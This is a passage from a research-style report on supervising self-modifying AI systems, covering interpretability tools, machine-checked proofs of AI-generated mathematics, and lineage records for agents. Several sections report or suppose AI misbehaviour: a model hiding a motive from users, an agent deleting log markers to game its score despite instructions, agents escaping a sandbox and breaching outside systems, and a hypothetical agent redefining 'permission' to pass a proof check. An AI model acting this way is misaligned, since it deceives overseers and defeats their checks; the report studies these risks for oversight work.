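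A better test would examine the part of the internal state that a description fails to capture. Researchers could allow longer descriptions and see which parts of this error disappear, then put the remainder back into the model and see whether its behaviour changes. A remainder that has a stable effect and persists however long the description is would be a good candidate for an alien concept, while one that changes nothing is probably noise.

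### Sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an older tool that rebuilds an activation without using words. It approximates each activation as a sum

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction called a feature, and each f is that feature's strength. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero, so only a few features describe any one activation. A person or another model then looks at the texts in which a feature is strongest and tries to label it. When Opus 4.6 calculated that a sum came to 491, for instance, one active feature corresponded to numbers ending in 91.

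An SAE is a simple calculation, so it has less room to invent things than a verbalizer, and it takes little compute to run. It can also isolate a feature that nobody manages to label. An NLA has to answer in words, so it would express an alien concept as the nearest familiar phrase or leave it out. SAEs are therefore better suited to finding structure first and interpreting it later.

A feature that people can recognise may have little effect on what the model computes. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues (not the team that studied inherited goal drift) on models trained on formal languages. Some SAE features closely tracked recognisable properties of the input but had little causal effect on the model's computation. Which features emerged also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the SAE.

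The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds also depend on its training data. In the trial with the hidden motive, the SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connects the biases. In earlier work, SAEs helped auditors find the motive only if the SAEs' training data included the invented documents. An SAE trained on general text could similarly lack a feature for something a self-modifying system had learned from its own data.

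Lin and Chanin (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the interpretability site Neuronpedia, that they fed SAE features directly into a verbalizer and got passable labels for some of them. They call the trial very unscientific and say they don't know why it worked.

### Representations that a model can report

NLAs measure what another model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead looked for the representations that a model can report itself. They begin with a small change to an activation in the middle of the network and calculate how it would affect the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives one table of numbers, J, for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for every word is

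scores = W × J × h

where W is the model's own table for turning final activations into words. The words with the highest scores are those that the activation tends to make the model produce at some point, across many contexts. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, because J is an average of what mathematicians call Jacobian matrices.

Each word has its own direction in the activations, and J-space is the set of points that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The part of an activation that lies in J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the activation's variance.

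The small part of a model's internal state that lies in J-space has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The part of the item's representation inside J-space carried only 6% to 7% of a typical concept's variance, but replacing it with the corresponding part for another item put that new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the part outside J-space did so in only 5% of trials.

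The other 90% of the activation can also represent things people have words for. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which a model read a passage in Spanish. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so some representation of Spanish outside J-space must have guided the writing.

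The model still wrote fluently and recalled facts from a passage after all its J-space contents were removed, but its success at multi-step reasoning dropped to nearly zero. A supervisor who reads J-space may therefore see much of the deliberate reasoning but miss well-practised habits. The lens also covers only concepts that match a single token in the model's vocabulary, though extensions can handle some longer phrases.

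Neither J-space nor NLAs can settle whether alien concepts exist, though both can reveal familiar content that a model has not written down. Pierucci and colleagues point out that a model could try to report everything about an internal distinction and still fail because no equivalent human concept exists.

### Using an old translator on a changed model

A translator such as an NLA is made for one version of a model, which is a problem when a system modifies itself. If the system changes only its scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, the same NLA should work for every version of the agent, because the underlying model stays the same. If the weights change, the old NLA has to be retested.

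Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model but did not study it carefully. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, did. They took four models with published NLAs and 20 existing variants of each. Light training had taught every variant to hint at a secret word without saying it. To measure how far this training moved the activations, they used

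shift = average squared change in the activation / V

where V is the original model's variance. A shift of 1 means that training moved an activation about as far as activations for unrelated prompts typically lie from their mean. The table shows the median shift and the average change in FVE when the old NLA read the new variants.

| Model | Shift, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in FVE |
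|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | 0.088 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | 0.097 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | 0.101 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | 0.177 | −0.075 |

For three of the four models, the original NLA worked about as well as before or better. For Llama it got worse, by far the most on prompts about the secret word, where the training had changed the model. An average over ordinary prompts would have hidden most of this loss. But Llama's NLA had been good enough to begin with that it still scored about as well on the variants as Qwen's NLA did on the original Qwen model.

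Heavy retraining had a much larger effect. Qwen2.5-Coder descends from the same base model as Qwen2.5-7B, but it was trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. The old NLA was no longer usable on it. This is only one case, but a successor that an AI system trained extensively would be more like Qwen2.5-Coder than like the secret-word variants.

A high FVE doesn't guarantee that an old verbalizer's descriptions will include what has changed in the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested this by applying unchanged verbalizers to 12 model variants with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions.

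A verbalizer might guess the surrounding text and describe that instead of the activation. To test this, Torrielli and colleagues compared variants of the same model at positions where the text was identical and contained none of the three words. The descriptions included the variant's own word at 12% to 25% of these positions and another variant's word at no more than 2.8%, so the information must have come from the activations.

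This is good evidence that an old verbalizer can detect a concept it has already learned, such as a moon, in a new role. But neither experiment tested a concept that a successor had formed and its ancestor lacked. The old verbalizer would have had no training in describing such a concept.

### Adapters and the cost of retraining

When a translator built for an earlier model fails on its successor, the successor may have new concepts, or it may represent the same concepts by different directions in its activations. Small trained converters, called adapters, could help distinguish these cases. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) used adapters to pass activations from several other models to the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B without changing the NLA. The cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction was 0.820 to 0.848, compared with 0.866 for Qwen2.5-7B.

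Adapters have also moved SAE features between models. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a 27-billion-weight verbalizer that received features from a 1-billion-weight model through an adapter labeled them better than a verbalizer trained specifically for the small model. A 4-billion-weight model showed no such gain.

If an adapter restored most of the lost FVE on a successor, much of the change was probably rearrangement. If it didn't, the successor might contain something new. The test is imperfect because the adapter has to fit everything into the old model's activations, so it could turn an unfamiliar concept into the nearest familiar one.

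Training a new NLA for each version takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, the joint training took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors, not counting the training on summaries, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. If a system of that size changed its weights 80 times, training a new NLA after each change would take 120 days on the same hardware. Torrielli and colleagues note that training a new verbalizer for every fine-tuned copy would take more resources than the audit.

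Reading the activations is slow as well, since the Claude NLAs generate about 500 tokens for each one. Auditors can avoid much of this work by choosing carefully which positions to describe. On three of four datasets, Torrielli and colleagues described only 5% of positions and kept 95.8% of the success rate they got from describing every position. The Jacobian lens should take much less compute to update than an NLA, because it needs only 1,000 prompts and doesn't require training a second model.

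### When the translator changes with the model

Besides having a better FVE, a new translator made from the new version inherits some of what that version learned. In the hidden-motive trial, the researchers started the NLA from the altered model, so it retained some information from the invented documents even though its own training data didn't include them. It could describe an idea that the SAE, trained on similar general data, did not capture.

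The same inheritance could hide a change in what a word means. If a successor gradually came to use "harmless" for any action that nobody will notice, a verbalizer copied from it might describe deleting a log file as a harmless edit. The reconstructor, copied from the same successor, would assign the same meaning to the word and rebuild the activation accurately. The FVE would be high and the English perfect, but the description would mislead a human reader. In the accumulation model, this is the case in which the measuring instrument drifts along with the system.

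The summaries that NLAs are trained on might limit shifts in what the verbalizer's words mean, because they tie its language to an outside writer. For Opus 4.6, however, Opus 4.5, its immediate predecessor, wrote the summaries. If each model in a series wrote the summaries for the next, it could pass on small shifts in meaning. Summaries written by people or by an unrelated model would be a more independent reference.

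There is some evidence that a verbalizer made from a model that hides something need not hide it too. The altered Haiku had learned to hide its motive from users, but the NLA made from it sometimes stated the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that training rewards a verbalizer for conveying everything in the activation, including what the model would not tell users. However, the altered model had learned to hide its motive in its replies, not in its activations. If a self-modifying system kept only versions whose activation descriptions looked harmless, selection could favour activations that the verbalizer describes poorly.

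A translator can also be a different model from the one it describes. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one model to describe another's activations, with an adapter that converts each activation into 64 inputs for the describing model. A translator from a separate lineage would be less likely to share the successor's private meaning of "harmless", though it might also lack the concepts needed to describe what is new. Developers could run this translator, the old one and a new one on the same activations. If the new translator's output described a harmless edit where the other two outputs mentioned hiding something, a person should check the log file.

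## Must results be understood, or is checking them enough?

A supervisor who can't interpret a model's activations could ignore them and check only its results. Mathematics is the best place to test this approach, because a computer can check every step of a proof, and in 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs faster than mathematicians could read them.

One view is that a result only needs a reliable check, since a theorem with a valid proof is true whether or not anyone can follow the proof. The opposing view is that people who collect results they can't explain don't know why those results hold, so they can't tell where else they might hold or which questions are worth asking next.

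### The dispute over the four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this in 1976. They listed almost 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that none of them could occur in the smallest map that needs a fifth colour, so no such map exists. Much of this work took a computer more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

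The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians had accepted a theorem whose proof they could not read and confirm from start to finish. He imagined a community of Martians with a mathematical genius called Simon, whose colleagues can follow his proofs at first but later can't, and begin to justify steps in their own work with "Simon says". Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting a computer. He did not reject the theorem, but he concluded that part of mathematics now rested on experimental evidence about machines.

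Someone who thinks checking is enough can accept nearly all of this. If the weak point is trust in the machine, they can use a more trustworthy machine, as Georges Gonthier did in 2005 when he had a general-purpose proof checker verify the whole argument.

The mathematician William Thurston argued for the importance of understanding in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought the controversy reflected people's desire to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He considered such understanding the purpose of the profession.

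Thurston also described what happened when he neglected it. Early in his career he quickly proved a series of results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He wrote them up for readers who already thought as he did. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field, although many questions remained. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his methods, and many people built on them. This is one man's recollection, and the two fields differed in other ways. But nobody claimed that his early theorems were wrong, so a better check would not have helped.

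### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs that a computer checks.

1. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement. Its terms have definitions, which rest on earlier definitions, down to a few basic notions.
2. Someone writes code that shows how the statement follows.
3. A small program called the kernel compares every step with a fixed list of logical rules. It applies the same rules to a student, a professor and a dishonest AI.
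4. If any step breaks a rule, the kernel rejects the proof.

When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions and the axioms (statements assumed without proof), unless the kernel has a fault. The kernel is short enough for specialists to inspect, and it stays the same size as proofs get longer.

Machine-checked proofs can save a reader a great deal of work. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a 249-page document. Each result came with a formal proof that a machine can recheck, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes. Someone who only wants to know whether the results are true can skip the arguments and read the formal statements and the definitions behind them.

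But somebody has to read the theorem's statement and definitions. In Lean's main library, dividing by zero gives zero, a convention that spares programmers from treating it as a special case. Lean will therefore accept a proof that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, with x = 0 as the example. Every step is valid, but the statement doesn't mean what a mathematician would expect. A theorem can also be empty. Lean would accept almost any claim about "every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3", because there are no such numbers. These mistakes are easy to spot in a one-line statement, but much harder to spot in a research theorem that depends on hundreds of definitions.

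AI systems have recently become good at translating ordinary proofs into Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have formalised 26 textbooks, but that the paper was full of errors. In September, Anthropic formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that the translation worked. By November, Anthropic said it could do the same job in 30 hours.

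In such cases the check achieved something readers had not. Harald Helfgott claimed in 2013 to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages and was not formally verified until November 2026. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that, according to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood. Axiom says it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

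The classification challenges the view that people must understand a result before they can use it. Many mathematicians wrote the proof, and the field relied on it although nobody understood all of it. They did understand its parts and could ask a colleague about the rest. Formal verification has made the theorem more certain, but still nobody understands the whole proof. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the construction of formal libraries, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

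### A certified theorem and a different paper

A formal proof certifies its own statement. It doesn't certify an accompanying paper, even one that claims to present the same argument.

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that an internal model had solved a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalisation and verification took another 17. Mathematicians then read the paper to try to learn how the proof worked.

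A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed on 6 October that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but readers had spent a month on an argument that no computer had checked. The same mismatch could occur when a self-modifying agent submits a formal proof of a change together with an explanation in English. A supervisor who approved the change because the explanation was clear would be relying on text that the formal proof does not guarantee.

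### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related results, in fields from algebra to theoretical computer science. One unreleased model produced them all. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that a result took, on average, roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

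Reports differ on how many results have formal proofs. OpenAI's announcement says only that "many" do. Techno-Science gives about 42% of the main results, Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* gives 300 results, and Quanta Magazine gives about a third. On any of these counts, more than half the results had no formal proof. The reports may differ partly because they counted different things. Forty-two per cent of the 722 manuscripts is 303, close to Tom's Hardware's 300, while 42% of the 372 groups is 156. OpenAI has also said it will keep adding formal proofs.

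OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them, because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 more. Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, had warned some months earlier that errors would spread as new results were built on faulty ones, and here one error affected three papers in the same release (Goldberg is quoted in The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* (2026)).

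Seventeen of the 722 papers, about 2%, were withdrawn or revised, but the error rate is unknown because nobody had read most of the others carefully. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that his concern is with the results that lack a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That list would help people judge where the model is reliable, which they can't do from its successes alone.

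Mathematicians who tried to read the manuscripts had mixed experiences. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague tried to read the paper and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers found nonsensical explanations, as well as results that others had already published.

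Lean would not have caught either of those last two faults, because its kernel accepts a valid proof whether or not the theorem is new, and it does not check the English text.

The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release hold a view close to Thurston's. They belong to AGMAI, an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes a long-standing norm that mathematicians should understand the arguments in their papers, verify them personally, and take responsibility for them. An AI can now produce an argument for someone who can do none of these things.

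The norm had a practical use as well as a moral one. An author who understood the proof could answer questions at a seminar, say which step was delicate, and guess whether the method would work on a related problem. For many of the new manuscripts, nobody can yet do this.

### What a checked result leaves open

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and published the argument with a formal version in Lean. The hypothesis says, roughly, that no method for setting yes-or-no switches to satisfy every condition on a list can avoid work that grows exponentially with the number of switches. Inc. Russia reports that hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis.

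Suppose the disproof is correct and its formal statement accurately expresses the intended claim. Checking it then shows that those papers rest on a false assumption, but not which of their conclusions are also false, since a conclusion can be true for some other reason. To find out, researchers must understand how the new method avoids the work that everyone had thought unavoidable, and then see whether the same trick applies to their own problem. Three specialists agreed to examine the proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. They also asked their colleagues to consider how to credit people who check and explain such results.

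People don't even have the means to check a third result. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang-Mills theory, a framework used throughout particle physics, is mathematically sound, but it is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Hindustan Times quotes the physicists as wanting first to be "convinced that it is correct".

### From a machine proof to a readable one

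People have explained some machine proofs. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. The proof used expressions so long that a reader could hardly keep track of them. Two years later Bernd Dahn published a reworked version that people could follow.

A more recent case is the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points in a plane. An OpenAI model disproved the longstanding conjecture about the answer. OpenAI reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. For the August results, OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts. In the October release, the paper on the Riemann zeta function was edited for readability, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated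 Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

These are all prominent results that experts had good reason to spend time on. They show that people can explain a machine proof when they try, but they are weak evidence about the hundreds of results that nobody has tried to explain. A more informative test would be to pick 30 of the 372 groups at random, give each to two specialists for a month, and record how many they could explain to a colleague.

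### Three reasons for not understanding

The complaints about AI results mix up separate problems.

| Problem | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too much to read | The port of Bun | More readers, sampling, automatic checks |
| Too hard to follow | The worst-written OpenAI manuscripts | A better explanation |
| Untranslatable | None documented | No explanation; people could only measure its effects |

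Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. Its conversion to a new form, called a port, covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. A careful reviewer who managed 300 lines an hour for seven hours a day would need about 255 working days to read it once, even if no line were difficult. Developers can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results, but this tests only the inputs somebody thought to try.

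The October manuscripts raise the same problem. If a specialist needed two weeks for each of the 372 groups, reading them all would take one person 744 weeks, or more than 14 years. The model's successful attempts took about 1,100 hours of computation, at three hours each.

Even a short paper can be too hard to follow if it skips steps, defines its terms badly or doesn't explain its strategy. This is a failure of legibility, as is the erosion that researchers measured in agents' code. The remedy is a clearer explanation from a person or a model.

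A mathematician who gives up on a paper after an afternoon can't tell whether the explanation was bad or the idea can't be put in terms humans understand. Hindustan Times describes the laboratories' recent papers as "almost impenetrable to human minds", which could mean either. But the other complaints about the manuscripts are about nonsensical passages and poor writing, which a good editor could fix.

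None of the results in these cases has proved impossible to translate into human terms. The closest candidate is the AlphaZero chess concept that a grandmaster seemed to learn although nobody could define it, but anyone can read the moves based on that concept.

A result can be untranslatable even if it has a formal proof. Every definition in Lean reduces to notions that people already understand, but a definition can still be too complicated to grasp. A model could introduce its own object with a 1,000-line definition and use it in proof after proof. People could check every theorem about the object and have no idea what it was for.

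Researchers could therefore look for such cases by searching machine-written libraries for definitions that the machine introduced, that many later proofs use, and that experts can't explain even after serious effort. To test whether a definition was needed, they could ask another system to prove the same theorems without showing it the definition. If the definition kept reappearing, that would be stronger evidence of an alien concept than any number of unreadable papers.

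The search would still miss distinctions that the model used to find a proof but never wrote into it, because a proof contains the steps that worked but not the model's reasons for trying them. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 groups.

### Ideas that people would not have had

A result can also seem alien because people were unlikely to think of it. Artiles and colleagues call the space of such ideas the alien space of science, which Pierucci and colleagues summarise as research directions that make scientific sense but are unlikely to come from existing research communities. Once somebody states such an idea, people can understand it, test it and add it to what they know.

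Some of the October results may belong in this space. Several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had generated certain questions that the manuscripts answer, because those questions were very specialised or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

If they are right, a system can find good questions without any person understanding its earlier answers. That weakens the claim that research will stall when people can't follow it, but it doesn't resolve the worry about who decides what research is for. If the reasons for ranking one question above another depended on results that no person understood, a mathematician could read each new question and still have no basis for saying that a different one mattered more. Anthropic considers Claude much worse than people at judging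 which goals are worth pursuing, so it is not yet normal for a system to choose the questions.

### Where there is nothing to check against

Mathematics is unusually well suited to relying on checks. People agreed on most of the definitions long ago, the rules of proof are fixed, and a correct proof covers every case. A developer deciding whether to run an AI system's successor has none of these advantages.

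A proof checker can still handle part of the decision. An engineer could define what it means for a program to write outside its own folder, and an agent could then prove that its new version never does so. But there is no accepted formal definition of deceiving a user, or of respecting the intentions behind an instruction. Even if an agent proved that it satisfies some proposed definition of honesty, people would still have to judge whether the definition was any good, and therefore what the proof means.

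Open-ended work has the same difficulty. A plan for a city's water supply may meet every listed requirement and still be bad because the list left something out, such as the people living on the hill where a reservoir would go. A program that only compares the plan with the list will miss this, but an engineer who understands why the plan puts the reservoir on that hill may notice it.

Self-modification adds the risk that the system tampers with the test. Zhang and colleagues saw this in a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which they tried to reduce how often an agent falsely claimed to have run a tool. A scoring function detected these false claims by looking for special markers in the agent's log. One agent could not edit the scoring function, but it scored highly by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone.

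More capable agents have gone further. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their sandbox during tests and breached Hugging Face's computer systems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). METR, which investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

A proof checker resists this kind of interference only if the code and definitions it relies on are protected too. Suppose an agent must prove, before each change to itself, that its next version will never delete a file without permission. It can't make the checker's kernel accept an invalid proof, but if it can edit the library of definitions, it might redefine "permission" to include any request that nobody has refused within a second. The kernel would then accept the proof, and the theorem's wording would be the same as before.

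The developers could prevent this by keeping the statement, its definitions and the kernel where the agent can't change them, and by keeping all three short enough for people to read and understand. Nobody would then have to read the proof itself, even if it were 13 million lines long.

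## Tracking lineage through successive modifications

A lineage record for a self-modifying agent lists each version's ancestors and what changed at each step. If version 50 starts behaving strangely, people can search the record for the change responsible, even if nobody could have predicted its effect. Developers can protect the record the way they might protect a proof checker's definitions, by keeping it out of the agent's reach.

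### What to record for each version

The table shows an invented entry for version 37 of a system that edits its own scaffold and trains on its own data.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parents | Version 31, which also read a log from version 28 |
| Exact change | 64 lines in two files, and a new weights file |
| Stated reason | "Retry a failed search once before giving up" |
| Training data | 2,000 examples by version 31, with its prompts and the filter used |
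| Evaluator | Test suite 12, 60 tasks, standard system prompt |
| Results | 34 tasks passed (version 31 passed 32) |
| Approval | Automatic, then a named engineer |

The evaluator matters because a score is hard to interpret without knowing the test that produced it. In the permission experiments, selecting programs by out-of-date scores kept unsafe ones in use for dozens of generations.

The record should also include changes that the system tried and dropped. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu et al., 2026) distinguishes updates that a system proposes from those it adopts. The agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine discards have no descendants, but counting them shows how many attempts each success took. If version 37 were the best of 40 candidates, its two extra passes would be weak evidence of improvement.

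### Code histories

Version-control software such as Git already keeps much of this record for code. It calculates each saved version's identifier from that version's contents and its parent's identifier. Altering an old version therefore changes the identifiers of all its descendants, and anyone who has kept the latest identifier can detect the alteration.

A code history also makes faults quicker to find. Suppose version 1 asks before deleting files and version 50 doesn't. A developer can test a version near the middle, see which half contains the change, and repeat. Six tests are enough to find which of the 49 changes introduced the fault, provided the fault persisted once it appeared. The developer can use a test that nobody had thought of when the system wrote those versions, as long as they still run. If an old version depended on a model that the model's developer has since withdrawn,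 the code alone won't be enough to run it.

The archive in Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine records test scores and side branches as well as code. It shows that two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. It also shows that many later agents descended from node 24, which introduced the tool for replacing a single string in a file.

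### Judging a version by its descendants

A lineage record can also guide the search for better versions. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, build on the Darwin Gödel Machine but choose parents partly by how well their descendants perform. An agent and all its descendants form a clade, a term from biology. The estimated value of an agent as a parent is

CMP = tests passed in the clade / tests attempted in the clade

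where CMP stands for clade metaproductivity. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests, but its two children pass only 2 and 1. Its CMP is 9/30 = 0.3. Agent B passes 4, and its children pass 6 and 8, so its CMP is 18/30 = 0.6. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A, which has the higher score, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would probably build on B.

Wang and colleagues tested the measure by comparing it with the best score that each agent's descendants later reached, leaving out results that would have made the comparison circular. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, with more weight given to estimates based on more tests, the correlation was 0.778, compared with 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure. Without that weighting, the two correlations were closer on SWE-bench, at 0.512 and 0.406, but far apart on Polyglot, at 0.873 and 0.357.

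The new method's best agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks, compared with 32 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's best. A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance, but the new method also used less than half the processor time.

An agent's own score is evidently a poor predictor of how its descendants will perform, which also matters for safety. As in the permission experiments, a version can pass every test and still cause problems later. Wang and colleagues used only coding scores, but developers could calculate the same ratio from safety tests and stop building on a branch whose descendants often fail. They would discover the problem only after building and testing some of those descendants.

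### Versions with more than one parent

In most self-improving coding systems, an agent studies one of its own failures and edits its code. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu, et al., 2026) introduces two other ways to learn from the archive. An agent can compare its logs from several tasks, or read the log of an agent from another lineage that attempted the same task.

Suppose agent 40 fails a task that agent 22 solved by running the tests before and after its edit. Agent 40 reads agent 22's log and writes code that does the same, which produces agent 41. The system never copies code from one agent to another, and it places agent 41 only on agent 40's branch. If someone later found a flaw in agent 22's method, the family tree would give them no reason to check agent 41.

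The record therefore needs a second link, from agent 41 to agent 22, which turns the tree into a network. In a tree, an agent ten steps from the root has ten ancestors. If every agent drew on two others, an agent could have, archive size permitting, 1,024 ancestors in the tenth generation back alone, and tracing the source of a fault would take much longer.

Developers have good reason to accept this complication. Liu and colleagues report that changes to the scaffold raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%.

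### Comparing each version with the root

Suppose a system goes through 50 changes, each moving it 0.02 from its parent on some scale, and a rule rejects any change larger than 0.05. Every change passes. If all the changes are in the same direction, version 50 is 50 × 0.02 = 1.0 from the root (the original version), or 20 times the limit for one step. If they are in random directions, the typical distance is only 0.02 × √50, or about 0.14. The comparisons with the parent are the same in both cases, so developers need to compare each version with the root too.

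A second rule could require a person to review any version more than 0.25 from the root. Under steady drift, this would stop version 13, at 0.26. The reviewer might approve it, since useful changes also add distance. But if each approved version became the new root, the next review would come at version 26, and the system could be 1.0 from the original root by version 50 with only three approvals. Developers should therefore keep the first version as a permanent reference, even if they add later ones.

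The choice of scale also affects how far small steps can add up. With an ordinary distance, 50 steps of 0.02 can't end more than 1.0 from the starting point. With 1 minus cosine similarity, a common way to compare activations or texts, just eight steps of 0.02 can exceed that total. Each step is a rotation of about 11.5 degrees, and eight of them in the same direction make about 92 degrees, or a distance of 1.03. The Goal Drift Index also uses cosine similarity, but it avoids this problem by comparing each answer with the original.

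### Inferring descent from weights

A developer can publish a signed record of where a model's weights came from. A program calculates a short identifier from the weights file, and the developer uses a private key to sign a statement linking that identifier to the model's parents and training data. Anyone can then check who signed the statement and whether the file has changed since. The statement could still be false if the developer lied or was mistaken about the data.

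Many models have no record of their parent, the model they were modified from. Hugging Face, which hosted about 2.9 million models in July 2026, lets people name a model's parent but doesn't require them to or check what they enter. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite an earlier finding that over 60% of the models on the site had no documented parent. They built a tool that tries to identify a model's parent from its weights.

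Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a descendant's weights still resemble its ancestor's. The tool samples weights at the same positions in every model and compares them with samples from 37 known base models. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool also compares other properties, such as how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer.

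Such figures need a baseline. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between models from Huawei and Alibaba and suggested that one derived from the other, which Huawei denied. People argued about the number for days before they saw it compared with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested 13 models whose makers had documented the parent model. Their tool picked the right parent every time and made no false match in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. If the comparisons were independent, the true false-match rate could still be up to about 3%, and the true miss rate up to about 21%, each at 95% confidence.

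The tool fails on some changes that self-modification could involve. SOLAR-10.7B came from a 32-layer model that its developers expanded to 48 layers, and the tool found no match because it compares models layer by layer. Reordering a network's weights without changing its behaviour also defeats three of the tool's four types of evidence.

A model can also have several parents, since people often merge the weights of existing models. If a weight is 0.2 in parent A, 0.6 in parent B and 0.3 in the merged model, parent B's share is (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.25. The tool estimates the shares from hundreds of thousands of weights at once. For Monarch-7B, the published shares were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But it can choose only from the list of candidates it is given. When the list for another model left out the true parent, the tool divided the shares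 among more distant ancestors.

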